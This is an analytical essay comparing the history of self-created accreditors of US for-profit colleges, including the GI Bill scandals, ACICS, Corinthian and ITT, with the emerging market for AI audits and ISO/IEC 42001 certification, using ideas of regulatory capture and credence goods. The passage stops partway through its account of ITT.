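# For-profit college accreditors and what they teach about AI auditing

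## Who sets standards, who checks, and who approves the checkers

In the United States, private agencies called accreditors decide which colleges are good enough for students to attend on federal grants and loans. The colleges fund these agencies and supply most of their board members. For-profit colleges gained access to public money through accreditors that their trade associations had created, and the largest of those agencies failed badly. A comparable market is now forming around artificial intelligence, with auditors and certifiers offering AI companies seals of approval. Some firms in this market both write the standard and approve the auditors, and legislators have begun to reward companies that pass.

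Both cases raise the question of when to trust a seal of approval from a self-created accreditor, meaning one that the organizations needing its approval founded or control. Being self-created does not by itself make an accreditor untrustworthy. Veterans Education Success' *Understanding College Accreditation's Current Weaknesses Through an Historical Lens* (2026) says that colleges have controlled their accreditors from the start, but it also credits the early university accreditors with a large part in the rise of American higher education. On this account, the founders' purpose made the difference. Universities wanted to defend scholarly standards against funders and diploma mills, whereas accreditation in the for-profit sector served mainly to give colleges access to federal subsidies, with no concern for scholarship or prestige to counter that aim.

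Purposes are hard to observe, though, and they drift. It is easier to see who does which job.

### Four roles

A seal of approval that matters involves four jobs: writing the standard, checking whether an organization meets it, approving the checkers, and attaching a benefit to passing. The benefit may be public money, entry to a market, insurance, or protection in court. One body can do several of these jobs.

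For an American college, the benefit of accreditation is access to federal student aid, which consists of grants, loans and subsidized work. Students who qualify can use the aid at any eligible college. The aid totaled about $114.1 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States* (2024). To become eligible, a college needs authorization from a state, certification of its finances and administration by the US Department of Education, and accreditation from an agency that the Department formally recognizes as a reliable judge of quality. About 37 agencies had this recognition for student-aid purposes in March 2024. Many colleges could hardly survive without accreditation, because they would lose the students who pay with federal money.

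The U.S. Department of Education accredits no college itself, and federal law bars it from controlling what colleges teach. That leaves the substantive judging to accreditors, which both develop the criteria and evaluate colleges against them, according to the Department's *Overview of Accreditation in the United States*. The college first writes a study of itself. A team of volunteers, mostly faculty and administrators from other colleges, then reads the study, visits the campus and reports to the agency's commission, which makes the accreditation decision. The agencies depend on the colleges they judge for both money and staff. Annual dues and review fees from colleges cover most of an agency's costs, and Education Next cites a 2016 study of 15 major agencies in which 67 percent of commissioners or board members worked at a college that their own agency accredited.

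An AI company certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage their AI systems, deals with a longer chain of bodies. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes the standard jointly with a sister organization but issues no certificates. Certification bodies issue them, and accreditation bodies approve the certification bodies. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced a certificate issued by Schellman Compliance, which was accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). A certification body can hold several accreditations. BSI (2026), a British standards and certification company, reported accreditation for this standard from ANAB, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and the Dutch accreditation body.

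An ISO 42001 certificate doesn't make its holder eligible for public money comparable to student aid, but customers can attach their own benefits to it. Microsoft's *SSPA Program Guide* sets out privacy, security and responsible-AI conditions for the company's suppliers. According to Drata's *Microsoft Supplier Security Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program v11 Overview*, version 11 of the program let suppliers whose work involved sensitive uses of AI present an ISO 42001 certificate instead of a separate independent assessment.

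| Role | US college | AI company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | College accreditor, on topics that federal law lists | ISO and its partner organization |
| Checks against it | The same college accreditor | Certification body, such as Schellman or BSI |
| Approves the checker | US Department of Education, through recognition | Accreditation body, such as ANAB or UKAS |
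| Attaches a benefit | Congress, through student aid | Customers, such as Microsoft |

The college accreditor appears twice in its column because it both writes the standards and checks colleges against them. It can therefore go easy on a college either by overlooking a failure or by writing a requirement that the college cannot fail. The second is much harder for an outsider to detect, since every decision will look correct. The Department can refuse or withdraw recognition, but as Education Next notes, federal law bars it from prescribing the standards an accreditor uses to judge student achievement.

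The ISO column separates the jobs more clearly, but its third row, approval of the checkers, is optional. A certification body may operate without accreditation, and ISO advises buyers that a lack of it does not necessarily mean the body is disreputable. But PECB's *Assuring Trust in AI*, an article from the certification industry, says that certificates from unaccredited bodies are often disregarded in procurement. Approval of the checkers therefore matters only to the extent that whoever grants the benefit requires it, which Congress does but a private customer might not.

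US financial auditing shows that these roles can be largely separated when a government wants them to be. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, describes the system. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the accounting rules, and accounting firms audit companies' disclosures. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals, registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees both boards. NTIA judged the structure relatively effective but acknowledged that it has critics.

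### Two meanings of "accreditation"

The word "accreditation" refers to different jobs in the two columns of the table, which can lead to a false comparison. A college accreditor approves colleges, while an accreditation body such as ANAB approves the firm that examines the AI company, rather than examining the company itself. ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements, and accreditation as formal recognition that a certification body operates according to international standards.

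The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) accredited many for-profit colleges, and the Department first stripped it of recognition in December 2016. Its counterpart in AI auditing is Schellman, or any other auditor that examines an AI company directly. ANAB has a similar name but a different function. The counterpart of federal recognition is whatever process approves the AI auditors.

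Proposals for AI use "accreditation" in its ISO sense. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for an accreditation program for auditors of the most capable AI systems and for an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the accounting oversight board. Both would oversee auditors, as the Department of Education oversees college accreditors. Some laws and bills likewise have a government license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems. The license corresponds to the Department's recognition, and the IVO to the college accreditor. IVOs would also share an awkward feature of college accreditors, since under the leading proposals, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out, developers would typically choose and pay the organization that certifies them.

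### Why buyers rely on seals

Buyers do not need an accreditor for chairs, because they can sit in one before paying. Economists call such products search goods. A restaurant meal is an experience good, because the customer learns its quality by eating it. With a credence good, such as car repair, the buyer often cannot verify the quality even afterwards. The car runs again, but the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

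Researchers have measured how often sellers exploit this ignorance. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a Swiss experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. It also cites an undercover study of garages in which more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. According to the review, a market can discipline dishonest experts without a seal, but buyers must at least be able to verify which service they received, or the seller must be liable for an insufficient one. Where neither condition holds, competition offers much less protection.

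Education fits the definition well. Veterans Education Success gives the reasons: the benefits arrive over decades, the student's own effort contributes to the result, and the college knows far more about its teaching than an applicant does. A graduate who cannot find work may blame the college, the labor market or herself, but she cannot know how she would have fared at another school. Applicants therefore rely on reputation and third-party seals.

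This argument needs more care when applied to AI, because "AI quality" covers both what a system produces and how its developer behaves. Some outputs are easy to check, as when a program crashes, but many are not. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) gives the examples of fabricated citations in a fluent answer, code that fails only in rare cases, and legal or medical advice that is wrong but persuasive to a layperson.

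A developer's safety practices are harder still to judge from outside. Customers do not see how a company tested a model before release, how well it guards the model against theft, or whether managers overruled the safety staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not close the gap, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Careless companies can also make much the same claims as careful ones while spending less. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and colleagues, distinguishes the mechanic's case from a variant that this resembles, in which the buyer cares how a product was made, as with organic food or tuna caught without harm to dolphins. Chatbot users cannot tell from the answers whether the developer secured the underlying model, just as people eating the tuna cannot taste how it was caught.

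An honest seal helps in such markets, but only to the extent that users understand it. Zhang and colleagues model two firms that each choose between a reliable AI system and a cheaper, faster, less reliable one. The reliable firm can buy a truthful certificate, which only a share λ of users can interpret. If reliability is worth *v* to a user and the slower response reduces that value by ℓ, buyers on average perceive an advantage of λ*v* − ℓ. Suppose *v* is 10 and ℓ is 3. When every user understands the certificate, the reliable system looks better by 7. When only one in five does, it looks worse by 1. For some levels of cost, both firms then choose the unreliable system, even though society would gain if one of them offered the reliable one.

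The model assumes that the certificate is true, which is in doubt when the accreditor is self-created. A student who cannot judge a college can judge its accreditor no better, and a hospital buying AI software cannot easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, so the seal is a credence good too. This is why the third role, approving the checkers, exists. Attaching a large benefit to the seal makes the problem worse, because it creates demand for the seal whether or not buyers believe in it. A college needs accreditation to receive student aid even if no applicant has heard of the agency.

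### Capture and what resembles it

Capture occurs when an overseer's decisions lastingly favour the interests of those it oversees. Scholars developed the idea for government regulators, and they have often found capture on thin evidence. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) therefore sets a demanding test. Anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest requires, specifically enough to be proved wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry benefits is not enough.

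A famous letter from 1892 illustrates the gap between suspecting regulatory capture and proving it. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because he expected it to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though generations of writers have quoted it as evidence that capture occurred.

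Self-created accreditors fit this test awkwardly. Industry action is easy to find when the industry appoints the board, but there may be no *shift* away from the public interest if the accreditor has served its founders from the start. It makes more sense to compare such an accreditor's decisions with what a competent, independent checker would have decided on the same evidence than with its own past decisions.

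The same comparison helps to separate capture from incompetence. An inept auditor should fail some sound organizations as well as pass unsound ones, while a captured auditor errs mostly in its clients' favor. But an auditor without enough staff to find faults will also pass nearly everyone, which makes it hard to distinguish from a captured one. Education Next reports that the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, found that accreditors were on average no more likely to sanction colleges with weak student outcomes than colleges with strong ones. Dependence on dues could produce that pattern, but so could caution about lawsuits, since financial failings are easier to prove in court than poor teaching.

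Bribery is narrower than capture. A bribe buys a particular decision from a particular person, usually secretly and illegally. Capture can happen openly without anyone breaking a rule, as when an agency funded entirely by its members' dues hesitates to expel members. Prosecutors can deal with bribery but have few legal grounds to act against capture.

Reliance on industry expertise is the hardest to tell apart from capture, because it is often the right policy. Professors sit on visiting teams because they know what a sound course looks like. Companies that build advanced AI systems hold much of the knowledge about how those systems fail, and supporters of IVOs assume that legislators understand the systems less well than developers do. An overseer that takes such advice and usually agrees with the industry may simply be well informed. The cases that matter are those where the evidence conflicts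 with the industry's interest and a refusal would seriously hurt an important member or client.

Even proven capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still benefits from the oversight, though less than it should, and strong when the public would be better off with no oversight or an entirely new overseer. If the seal is voluntary and few people notice it, strong capture may do little damage. If public money or legal protection depends on the seal, a captured accreditor not only fails to warn the public, but with each approval also sends students and subsidies to a college, or shields a company in court, without a real check.

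## How for-profit colleges came to have their own recognized accreditors

For-profit schools had trade associations long before any federal money depended on accreditation. In 1912 Benjamin Franklin Williams, who ran a commercial college in Des Moines, Iowa, met 22 other heads of private business schools in Chicago, and they founded the National Association of Accredited Commercial Schools. The association later became the Association of Independent Colleges and Schools (AICS) and, in 1991, ACICS, which lost federal recognition for the first time in 2016.

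"Accredited" then meant only that the association had accepted a school as a member, according to Imagine America's *Heritage Series Part II*, a history from a group that promotes career colleges. An owner applied with recommendations from other school owners, local bankers and public school officials, and the association's board decided. Williams wanted higher standards, but in stating the association's mission he also promised "to protect the interest and enlarge the usefulness of member schools".

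The association tried to discipline its members. By 1920 it required each member to subscribe to a code that forbade exaggerated advertising and guarantees of jobs, two of the practices behind the later scandals. A "vigilance committee" handled complaints and occasionally visited schools, though Imagine America names no school that was expelled.

A rival group of business schools, formed in 1931, questioned whether any organization had the authority to accredit its own members, according to Imagine America's *Setting a Standard for Career Education*. Correspondence schools had their own body, the National Home Study Council, founded in 1926. During the Second World War, its director brought the competing business-school groups together in a joint council, which offered their classrooms to the government for the war effort. School owners had seldom gone to Washington before then, but the city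 became the center of the sector's activity.

### The first GI Bill

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for veterans to study or train at any school that their state or the Veterans Administration (VA) had approved. The VA sent tuition straight to the school. *Truman, Eisenhower, and the First GI Bill Scandal* (Whitman, 2017) reports that owners of for-profit schools charged the maximum the VA would pay, falsified attendance and cost records, and billed for students who had never enrolled. Veterans had little reason to object, since they were not borrowing the money. Some signed up for television repair courses and dropped out once they had the free television. The number of for-profit schools tripled in five years, and more veterans used their benefits at for-profit vocational schools than at public and nonprofit colleges.

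In January 1950 the VA's administrator, Carl Gray, sent Congress a report on the program. The VA had identified 1,237 schools with irregular or questionable practices, and 963 of them, or 78 percent, were for-profit. Gray counted more than 7,500 for-profit schools on the VA's approval lists in 1949, which suggests that the VA had identified about one in eight of them. The share with such practices may have been higher, because the VA had too few staff to monitor the schools properly.

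A House committee under Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat, then spent 13 months on the subject and assembled case files on 258 for-profit schools. In February 1952 it reported that about 50 court cases had ended in convictions of schools or their executives and that 90 more were pending. It concluded that hundreds of millions of dollars had been spent on worthless training. A presidential commission later cited an estimate that only 20 percent of the 1,677,000 veterans who attended for-profit schools had finished their courses.

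State agencies had given most of the approvals that failed. The presidential commission's staff found that these agencies' standards varied widely and in some states hardly existed. The scandal therefore gave Congress no particular reason to trust officials over private accreditors, and Congress turned to the accreditors.

### The 1952 law

In July 1952 the U.S. Congress passed the *Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1952*, which covered veterans of the Korean War. Under the act, the VA paid the veteran instead of the school. A full-time student without dependents received $110 a month for tuition, books and living costs, so he paid for an overpriced course himself. Whitman credits this change with stopping the sector's growth almost immediately.

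The law also created two routes to approval. If a nationally recognized accrediting agency had accredited a course, the state could rely on that accreditation, and the school had to supply little more than its catalog and proof of adequate student records. For an unaccredited course, the school had to submit a certified catalog covering twelve listed topics, from its refund policy to an outline of each course, and the state had to investigate. To make the easier route work, Congress told the US commissioner of education to publish a list of the accrediting agencies he considered a "reliable authority as to the quality of training".

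From 1952, an accreditor could also exempt a for-profit school from two checks that Congress had designed for such schools. The act's best-known safeguard barred the VA from enrolling new veterans in a course if the VA or the school was already paying charges for more than 85 percent of its students, on the theory that a worthwhile course should attract some people who spent their own money. This rule applied only to nonaccredited courses below college level at proprietary schools. A veteran in a nonaccredited course also lost his allowance for absences beyond 30 days a year, while a veteran in an accredited course only had to follow the school's own attendance policies.

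Congress relied on accreditors because the VA and the states were overwhelmed, the accreditors cost the government almost nothing, and past experience had discouraged federal officials from judging colleges themselves. In 1911 Kendrick Babcock of the federal Bureau of Education had classified American colleges by how well their graduates did in graduate school. The colleges protested so fiercely that President Taft ordered the list withheld, and President Wilson let the order stand.

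The legal argument for the arrangement rested on three assumptions by Congress, which Finkin (1995) sets out in *The Unfolding Tendency in the Federal Relationship to Private Accreditation*: reliable accreditors of national standing already existed, using their decisions would keep the federal government out of the classroom, and the commissioner would merely record which agencies they were. In *Who Watches the Watchman?*, Finkin (2009) compares this to a government purchasing rule that requires approval from Underwriters Laboratories, a private tester of electrical equipment. Such a rule does not give the laboratory public power, because the laboratory would test toasters the same way if the government bought none.

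I think that comparison gives the best available test of when a government can safely borrow a private seal.

The test is whether the accreditor would make the same decisions if no public benefit followed from them. An accreditor that an industry sets up to obtain that benefit fails the test from the start.

### How the associations gained recognition

Earl McGrath, the commissioner in 1952, did not have the staff to review accreditors in depth. According to Whitman, he published the list already in his office's directory, which left out several young accreditors of trade schools. McGrath reportedly feared that adding them would let in diploma mills along with legitimate schools.

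His successors were more accommodating. The dates below come from the industry's own accounts: ACICS's *Accreditation Criteria* (2015), a short history by DEAC (the home-study accreditor's current name), and *Celebrating 50 Years* by ACCSC, which accredits trade and technical schools.

| Association | Founded | Accrediting body at work | Federal recognition | Accreditor's later name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
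| Business schools | 1912, by 23 school heads | By 1956 | 1956 | ACICS |
| National Home Study Council | 1926, by correspondence schools | 1955 | 1959 | DEAC |
| National Association of Trade and Technical Schools | March 1965, by educators from 35 schools | October 1965 | August 1967 | ACCSC |

Two shorter accounts are each right about only some of these accreditors. Whitman says the trade schools' accreditors joined the federal list in the late 1950s, which is right for the business and home-study schools but about a decade too early for the trade and technical schools. Veterans Education Success says the sector organized its accreditors after the Higher Education Act of 1965. That roughly fits the trade schools and the cosmetology schools, whose two accrediting commissions both began work in 1965. The two merged in 1968, and from 1970 the merged body had a permanent administrative staff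 of one director and two clerks, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later reported.

The home-study council set up its accrediting commission 29 years after its own founding and three years after Congress had made accreditation valuable. The trade schools' leaders met federal officials to discuss recognition in December 1966, a month before they published their first list of accredited schools. Both bodies give quality as their purpose, and they may have been sincere, but the timing makes it hard to argue that they would have done the same work without the government.

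All three associations gained recognition under criteria that the commissioner had issued in 1952. Finkin notes that these criteria followed the existing practice of traditional colleges' accreditors. The Office of Education, the forerunner of today's Department, created a dedicated accreditation staff only in 1968 and first revised the criteria in 1969. Until 1988, its policy was to list only one agency per field, so a business school that wanted recognized accreditation in its field had to get it from its own trade association.

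### Student loans and the first warnings

Congress's experience with the GI Bill at first made it cautious about lending to students at for-profit schools. When it created the first federal student loans in 1958, it limited them to public and nonprofit colleges. In 1965 the Johnson administration proposed to let for-profit trade schools into the same guaranteed-loan program as traditional colleges. Congress refused and set up two programs instead, so that it could adjust each one separately if problems appeared. The vocational program was much smaller, with an estimated $19 million in insured loans compared with up to $1.4 billion for the college program. Three years later Congress merged the two, which removed any effective cap on lending to students at for-profit schools.

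According to Finkin, accreditation suited these schools badly. Accreditors had learned to judge whole institutions, which made sense for a college that would look much the same in ten years, but a student of barbering or dog grooming needs to know whether the individual course is good. Estimates of the number of for-profit schools ranged from 7,000 to 30,000, and any of them might close, reopen, change owners or replace its courses with little notice. Finkin gives several possible reasons why Congress kept the system anyway, including lobbying by the schools' trade associations, the cost of federal inspection and the weakness of state regulators, but does not choose between them.

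Lending grew fast. Whitman reports that the DeVry Institute of Technology had 2,663 students with federally insured loans in 1970 and 69,934 in 1973. Advance Schools, a correspondence school with more than 80,000 students at its peak, went bankrupt in 1975 and left more than $100 million in guaranteed loans outstanding. By then borrowers from for-profit schools accounted for 88 percent of the money paid out on delinquent loans.

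In a 1971 *Washington Post* series on career schools, Carl Bernstein wrote that the accreditation seal was "bestowed by the same businessmen who operate the private schools", when it should have come from experts in the trades they taught. He also found that the District of Columbia and at least 20 states did not regulate such schools at all, so students there had little besides the seal to judge a school by.

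In June 1973 the Office of Education wrote to AICS after thirteen of its accredited schools had closed within eight months. Many of their students had used federally insured loans to pay in advance for teaching they never received. John Proffitt, who headed the federal accreditation staff, wrote that questionable recruiting had usually led to very high dropout rates before the closures, and that many of the schools could not afford the refunds they owed. An accreditor could have noticed both problems by looking at the schools' enrollment records and accounts.

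In at least one case, AICS did know what a school was doing. A school in San Antonio was sending recruiters to the welfare office on days when people collected food stamps. The head of AICS described this in a confidential memo, adding that many of the recruits were migrant farm workers who would soon leave the area and drop out, at a large profit to the school. Incompetence is a poor explanation for inaction when the person in charge understands the scheme this well. Still, this is one memo about one school, and we can't calculate a failure rate from the thirteen closures without knowing how many schools AICS accredited.

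Terrel Bell wrote in 1988 that some of the accrediting associations "were creatures of the owners", with self-serving policies meant to qualify their schools for federal money. Bell had overseen the loan program as education commissioner under Nixon and Ford, and later became Reagan's first education secretary. He had some reason to spread the blame, since Congress had questioned him in 1976 about defaults during his tenure. Whitman, who collected much of this evidence, was chief speechwriter to Arne Duncan, Obama's education secretary. But the critics he quotes include several Republicans as well as Democrats, and they reached similar conclusions over two decades.

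GAO's *School Accreditation* (1990) examined seven agencies that accredited for-profit schools and found that between fiscal years 1985 and 1989 they had accredited 1,880 schools and denied 281 applications. This refusal rate of about 13 percent is some evidence that the agencies were not simply selling accreditation. But it does not show that they refused the right schools, and an association can turn away an applicant much more easily than it can expel a member that pays dues and votes.

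According to Veterans Education Success, a Senate investigation led by Sam Nunn reported in 1991 that it had found unqualified instructors, inadequate facilities and mislabeled programs at fully accredited for-profit schools, and that the sector's lobbying groups ran its accreditors. These ties had grown closer in 1990, when the trade and technical schools' association joined with AICS and its accrediting commission became part of the new Career College Association. In 1992 Congress ordered accreditors to separate from trade associations.

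### Why the older accreditors are a hard case

A self-created accreditor is one that the schools it accredits both control and need. In 1912 the for-profit business schools controlled their association, but a school could operate without joining it. Schools came to need accreditation later, as Congress tied first veterans' benefits and then student loans to it.

By this definition, the regional accreditors of traditional colleges are self-created too. Four regional associations formed between 1885 and 1895, and two more had followed by 1924. Their members voted on the standards and supplied the people who applied them, and after 1952 their approval could also qualify a college for federal money. Yet Veterans Education Success, a severe critic of accreditation today, describes the decades after the Second World War as a golden age in which regional accreditation was reliable. If that is right,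 something other than control by members must distinguish the regional accreditors from the accreditors of for-profit colleges.

One difference is what the founders wanted. American universities in the late nineteenth century could not tell which high schools prepared their pupils properly. The University of Michigan began inspecting high schools itself in 1871, and the University of Wisconsin followed in 1877. A professor visited each school every year and examined its facilities, curriculum and teaching. Graduates of an approved school could then enter the university without further examination if their principal recommended them. The university paid for the inspections because its own professors would have to teach the students from approved schools, including any unprepared students a lenient inspector let through.

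The regional associations grew out of the same problem. The Middle States association first aimed to standardize the qualifications for college admission, according to MSCHE's *Highlights from the 90-Year History* (2009). When the associations later began accrediting colleges, their members still had some reason to want accurate judgments, because they admitted one another's transfer students and graduates. Business schools had much less reason to want them, because they rarely taught each other's graduates. But the regional founders were self-interested too, and wanted to keep government at a distance, as the fate of Babcock's list suggests.

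The two kinds of accreditor also differed in who judged the schools. Regional accreditors relied on practicing faculty, whose loyalty was partly to their discipline and whose salaries did not depend on how many students the inspected college enrolled. Veterans Education Success argues that accreditation therefore helped professors resist administrators and funders who might have accepted lower standards. The for-profit accreditors copied the self-study and the visiting team, but their schools had no tenured faculty with a say in how they were run. The home-study council's accrediting commission consisted of representatives of its member schools.

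Colleges also gained less from accreditation in the regional accreditors' early decades. It brought prestige and made it easier for students to transfer or enter graduate school, but most of a college's income came from the state, a church or donors. Losing accreditation would have embarrassed a college without forcing it to close. Accreditors could therefore refuse approval more easily, and colleges had less reason to mislead the visiting team.

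It is hard to say how much credit the regional accreditors deserve. Veterans Education Success infers their success largely from the rise of American universities, which also had generous state funding and the support of foundations such as Carnegie. It adds that deliberate abuse was almost unheard of among traditional colleges at the time. If so, the accreditors had few dishonest members to catch, and their good record may reflect the colleges' honesty more than the accreditors' checks. Finkin points to a weakness in the regional associations, which by the middle of the century had come to judge each college by the mission it set for itself and resisted measuring what students achieved.

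University inspection of high schools, the stricter arrangement, died out in the 1930s because professors' time was expensive and communities resented outsiders who could downgrade the local school. State education authorities took over the job, while the regional accreditors survived. Veterans Education Success argues that as state support shrank and colleges came to depend on tuition, much of it from federal grants and loans, administrators who worried about enrollment displaced the faculty, and the accreditors grew reluctant to endanger any member's survival. The members had always controlled the accreditors, but now they had more to lose from an honest refusal.

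## The ACICS case and what control by members did

By 2015 ACICS was the largest national accreditor, and its approval gave 725 campuses access to about $3.3 billion a year in federal student aid. Miller (2016), in *ACICS Must Go*, calculated that 17 companies and colleges received 52 percent of this aid over three years, and all 17 had faced investigations, lawsuits or settlements with state or federal authorities. ITT, a chain of technical colleges, ran about 140 campuses, close to a fifth of the total. Miller wrote for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and wanted the government to stop recognizing ACICS.

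A Department of Education analyst said that the vast majority of ACICS members belonged to it for access to student aid, speaking at a June 2016 hearing held by NACIQI, the committee that advises the department on accreditors (NACIQI, 2016).

### Who ran ACICS and who paid for it

Fifteen unpaid commissioners decided whether a college received accreditation. They were nominated or appointed to the council, according to Anthony Bieda, then a vice president of ACICS. In early 2016 the news organization ProPublica reviewed everyone who had served since 2010 and found that two-thirds were executives of for-profit colleges while they served. A third came from colleges that faced consumer-protection lawsuits, investigations by state attorneys general or special federal monitoring of their finances.

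This broke no federal rule. According to Ithaka S+R's *The Problems of Accreditation of For-Profit Institutions*, the Department required only that one-seventh of an accreditor's commissioners represent the public, which for a council of 15 means three people. Members also had a say in the standards. In 2016, Department staff complained, among other things, that ACICS's members had not yet fully approved its latest revisions. Members' fees also funded the agency, so it earned more when it oversaw more colleges.

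Al Gray, who ran ACICS until April 2016, told ProPublica that commissioners could not sit in on hearings about their own colleges. That rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a commissioner could still treat a competitor leniently because its executives might later judge his own college. Recusal from single cases also doesn't limit colleges' influence over the rules. Miller reports that when ACICS designed a way to verify colleges' job-placement rates, it relied on a working group of 11 institutions. Seven of them, including Corinthian Colleges and ITT, had faced legal trouble over placement rates, though none of the seven had admitted wrongdoing. Someone from Corinthian helped present the result.

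### How ACICS checked a college

A team of evaluators visited each campus every three to five years, usually for two or three days, and worked through a checklist of hundreds of standards. A staff member told NACIQI that ACICS had dropped written narratives about a decade earlier because teams struggled to finish them on site. ACICS did not publish the teams' reports. Ralph Wolff, a committee member who had once led a regional accreditor, had read some of them and found mostly ticked boxes and few recommendations.

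Between visits, each college reported how many students it had retained and how many graduates had found jobs. ACICS required at least 60 percent on both measures. Most other national accreditors asked for a completion rate instead of a retention rate. A completion rate is harder to meet because students must finish the course, not just return for another year. Of the other accreditors that set a minimum job placement rate, only one set it as low as ACICS did. ACCSC, the trade schools' accreditor, required 68 percent.

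A placement rate is only useful if the reported jobs exist. At Westwood College's Anaheim campus in 2014, the ACICS team made 18 calls to check placements from programs that appear to have enrolled several hundred students, and reached someone eight times. At Computer Systems Institute, a college in Illinois and Massachusetts, ACICS tried to verify 15 of 255 reported placements from a health care program. The Department later found that the college had listed 42 graduates of that program as working for companies that did not exist.

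If those 42 were among the 255, a random sample of 15 names would have included at least one of them about 94 percent of the time. So the sample, though small, was probably large enough to catch this fraud. The problem may have been what a team did when nobody answered, since a caller with two days on site would struggle to tell a fictitious employer from a wrong number. ACCSC required colleges seeking to renew their accreditation to hire an outside firm, with no other financial tie to the college, to verify at least half of all placements.

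ACICS knew that its checks were weak. In 2011 it promised the Department that it would start verifying placement rates. In 2013 it described a plan to use outside verifiers, but it then found them too expensive and gave the work to an employee. By the Department's account, the promised verification did not begin until January 2016.

### What it took to lose accreditation

ACICS could postpone a decision, order a college to "show cause" why it should keep its accreditation, put it on probation, or withdraw its accreditation. In December 2011 it ordered Career Education Corporation, a large chain, to show cause, but it lifted the order for most campuses within months. In 2012 it suspended three campuses of American Commercial College.

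Colleges could fight sanctions. Steve Porcelli, the department analyst who led the reviews of ACICS in 2011 and 2016, told NACIQI that colleges' lawyers would find a minor flaw in the wording of a standard and win on internal appeal. If they lost the appeal, they went to court, and in at least one case a judge thought ACICS had been too tough. Accreditors lack the government's legal immunities, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them from sanctioning colleges.

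According to the department staff's report, ACICS also gave no weight to outside evidence of misconduct unless a court had confirmed the misconduct in a final judgment. Such judgments were rare because state attorneys general usually settled with colleges, and the colleges usually admitted no fault. Anne Neal, a lawyer on the committee, defended part of ACICS's reasoning. She argued that a settlement is not proof of guilt, and she thought the staff were treating it as if it were. But an accreditor, unlike a criminal court, can send its own people to investigate.

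According to the staff report, at least three times other authorities acted against a college over false or low placement rates while ACICS had irrefutable evidence of the same problem and left the college accredited. That evidence often came from ACICS's own visiting teams. At the Michigan Jewish Institute, the visiting team could not make sense of the transcripts or work out who was on the staff, but when the Department asked about the college, ACICS replied that everything was fine. In Wisconsin, a state licensing agency repeatedly found that a college's placement figures were unreliable and copied ACICS on the letters, and ACICS did nothing.

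### Corinthian

Corinthian Colleges received about $1.4 billion a year in federal aid, much of it through campuses called Everest. ACICS accredited 35 of its campuses in 2005 and 57 in 2013. Other accreditors, including ACCSC, approved the rest, so it is possible to compare how ACICS and ACCSC treated the same owner. The dates below come from Miller and ProPublica, except for the 2014 monitoring, which a NACIQI member mentioned at the hearing.

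| When | What others did | What ACICS did |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | In December ACCSC orders an Everest campus in Georgia to show cause over job placement, then questions its figures for 16 months | Names four Everest campuses to its honor roll |
| 2013 | California's attorney general sues Corinthian late in the year over false advertising and placement rates | Renews several campuses and names another to the honor roll |
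| Early 2014 | ACCSC requires independent checks of a quarter of placements (May) | Seats a Corinthian executive vice president, Beth Wilson, on its council |
| Summer 2014 | The Department delays Corinthian's aid, and the company agrees to close or sell its campuses | Takes no public action, though it puts Corinthian on closer employment monitoring at some point in the year |
| Autumn 2014 | ACCSC warns all of its Corinthian campuses and ends the accreditation of two | Names two Everest campuses to the honor roll (November) |
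| December 2015 | Corinthian is already bankrupt | Orders three campuses to show cause |

The attorney general's suit alleged that Wilson had ordered employees to alter placement statistics. She did not answer ProPublica's questions, and she left the council in mid-2014. Another Corinthian manager, David Luce, handled the company's accreditation and was a commissioner from 2008 to 2013.

ProPublica places the last honor roll entry a few months before the Department acted, while Miller places it about five months after. Miller's version, which names the campuses, is more specific and more embarrassing. The honor was for an "excellent understanding" of the accreditation process, so a college could earn it by handling the paperwork well, regardless of the quality of its teaching. By Miller's count, ACICS gave the honor 90 times between 2010 and 2015 to campuses of companies that were under investigation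 at around the same time. An investigation clearly did not disqualify a campus, but without the total number of entries, we can't tell whether troubled companies received the honor at a higher rate than others.

*Hooked on Accreditation* (Flores, 2015) describes a June 2015 Senate hearing where Elizabeth Warren asked Gray how Corinthian had stayed accredited until it collapsed. Gray said that ACICS had found no evidence that the company lied to or defrauded students. He acknowledged that accreditors make mistakes but added, "This was not one of those mistakes." ACICS later told the Center for American Progress that it had reviewed Corinthian campuses 106 times and found 31 issues at 22 campuses, and that the company had fixed nearly all of the issues.

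That reply suggests how a team could visit often and still miss the fraud. Bieda, who succeeded Gray, told NACIQI that the agency's methods suited a college with a few branches but worked badly for a company with more than a hundred, where a fault at one branch might come from a decision at headquarters.

The federal government eventually canceled $5.8 billion in loans for former Corinthian students, according to New America's *Meet the Would-Be Accreditors Tied to Predatory For-Profit Colleges* (2025). That is about four times the federal aid the company received in a year.

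### ITT

The warnings about ITT began earlier and lasted longer. In 2007 a whistleblower sued, alleging that the company had made false claims to obtain federal aid. A Senate committee began investigating in 2010 and found aggressive recruiting and many students who left without a degree. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened an investigation in 2013 and later sued ITT over predatory lending. In 2014 a dozen state attorneys general were investigating the company.

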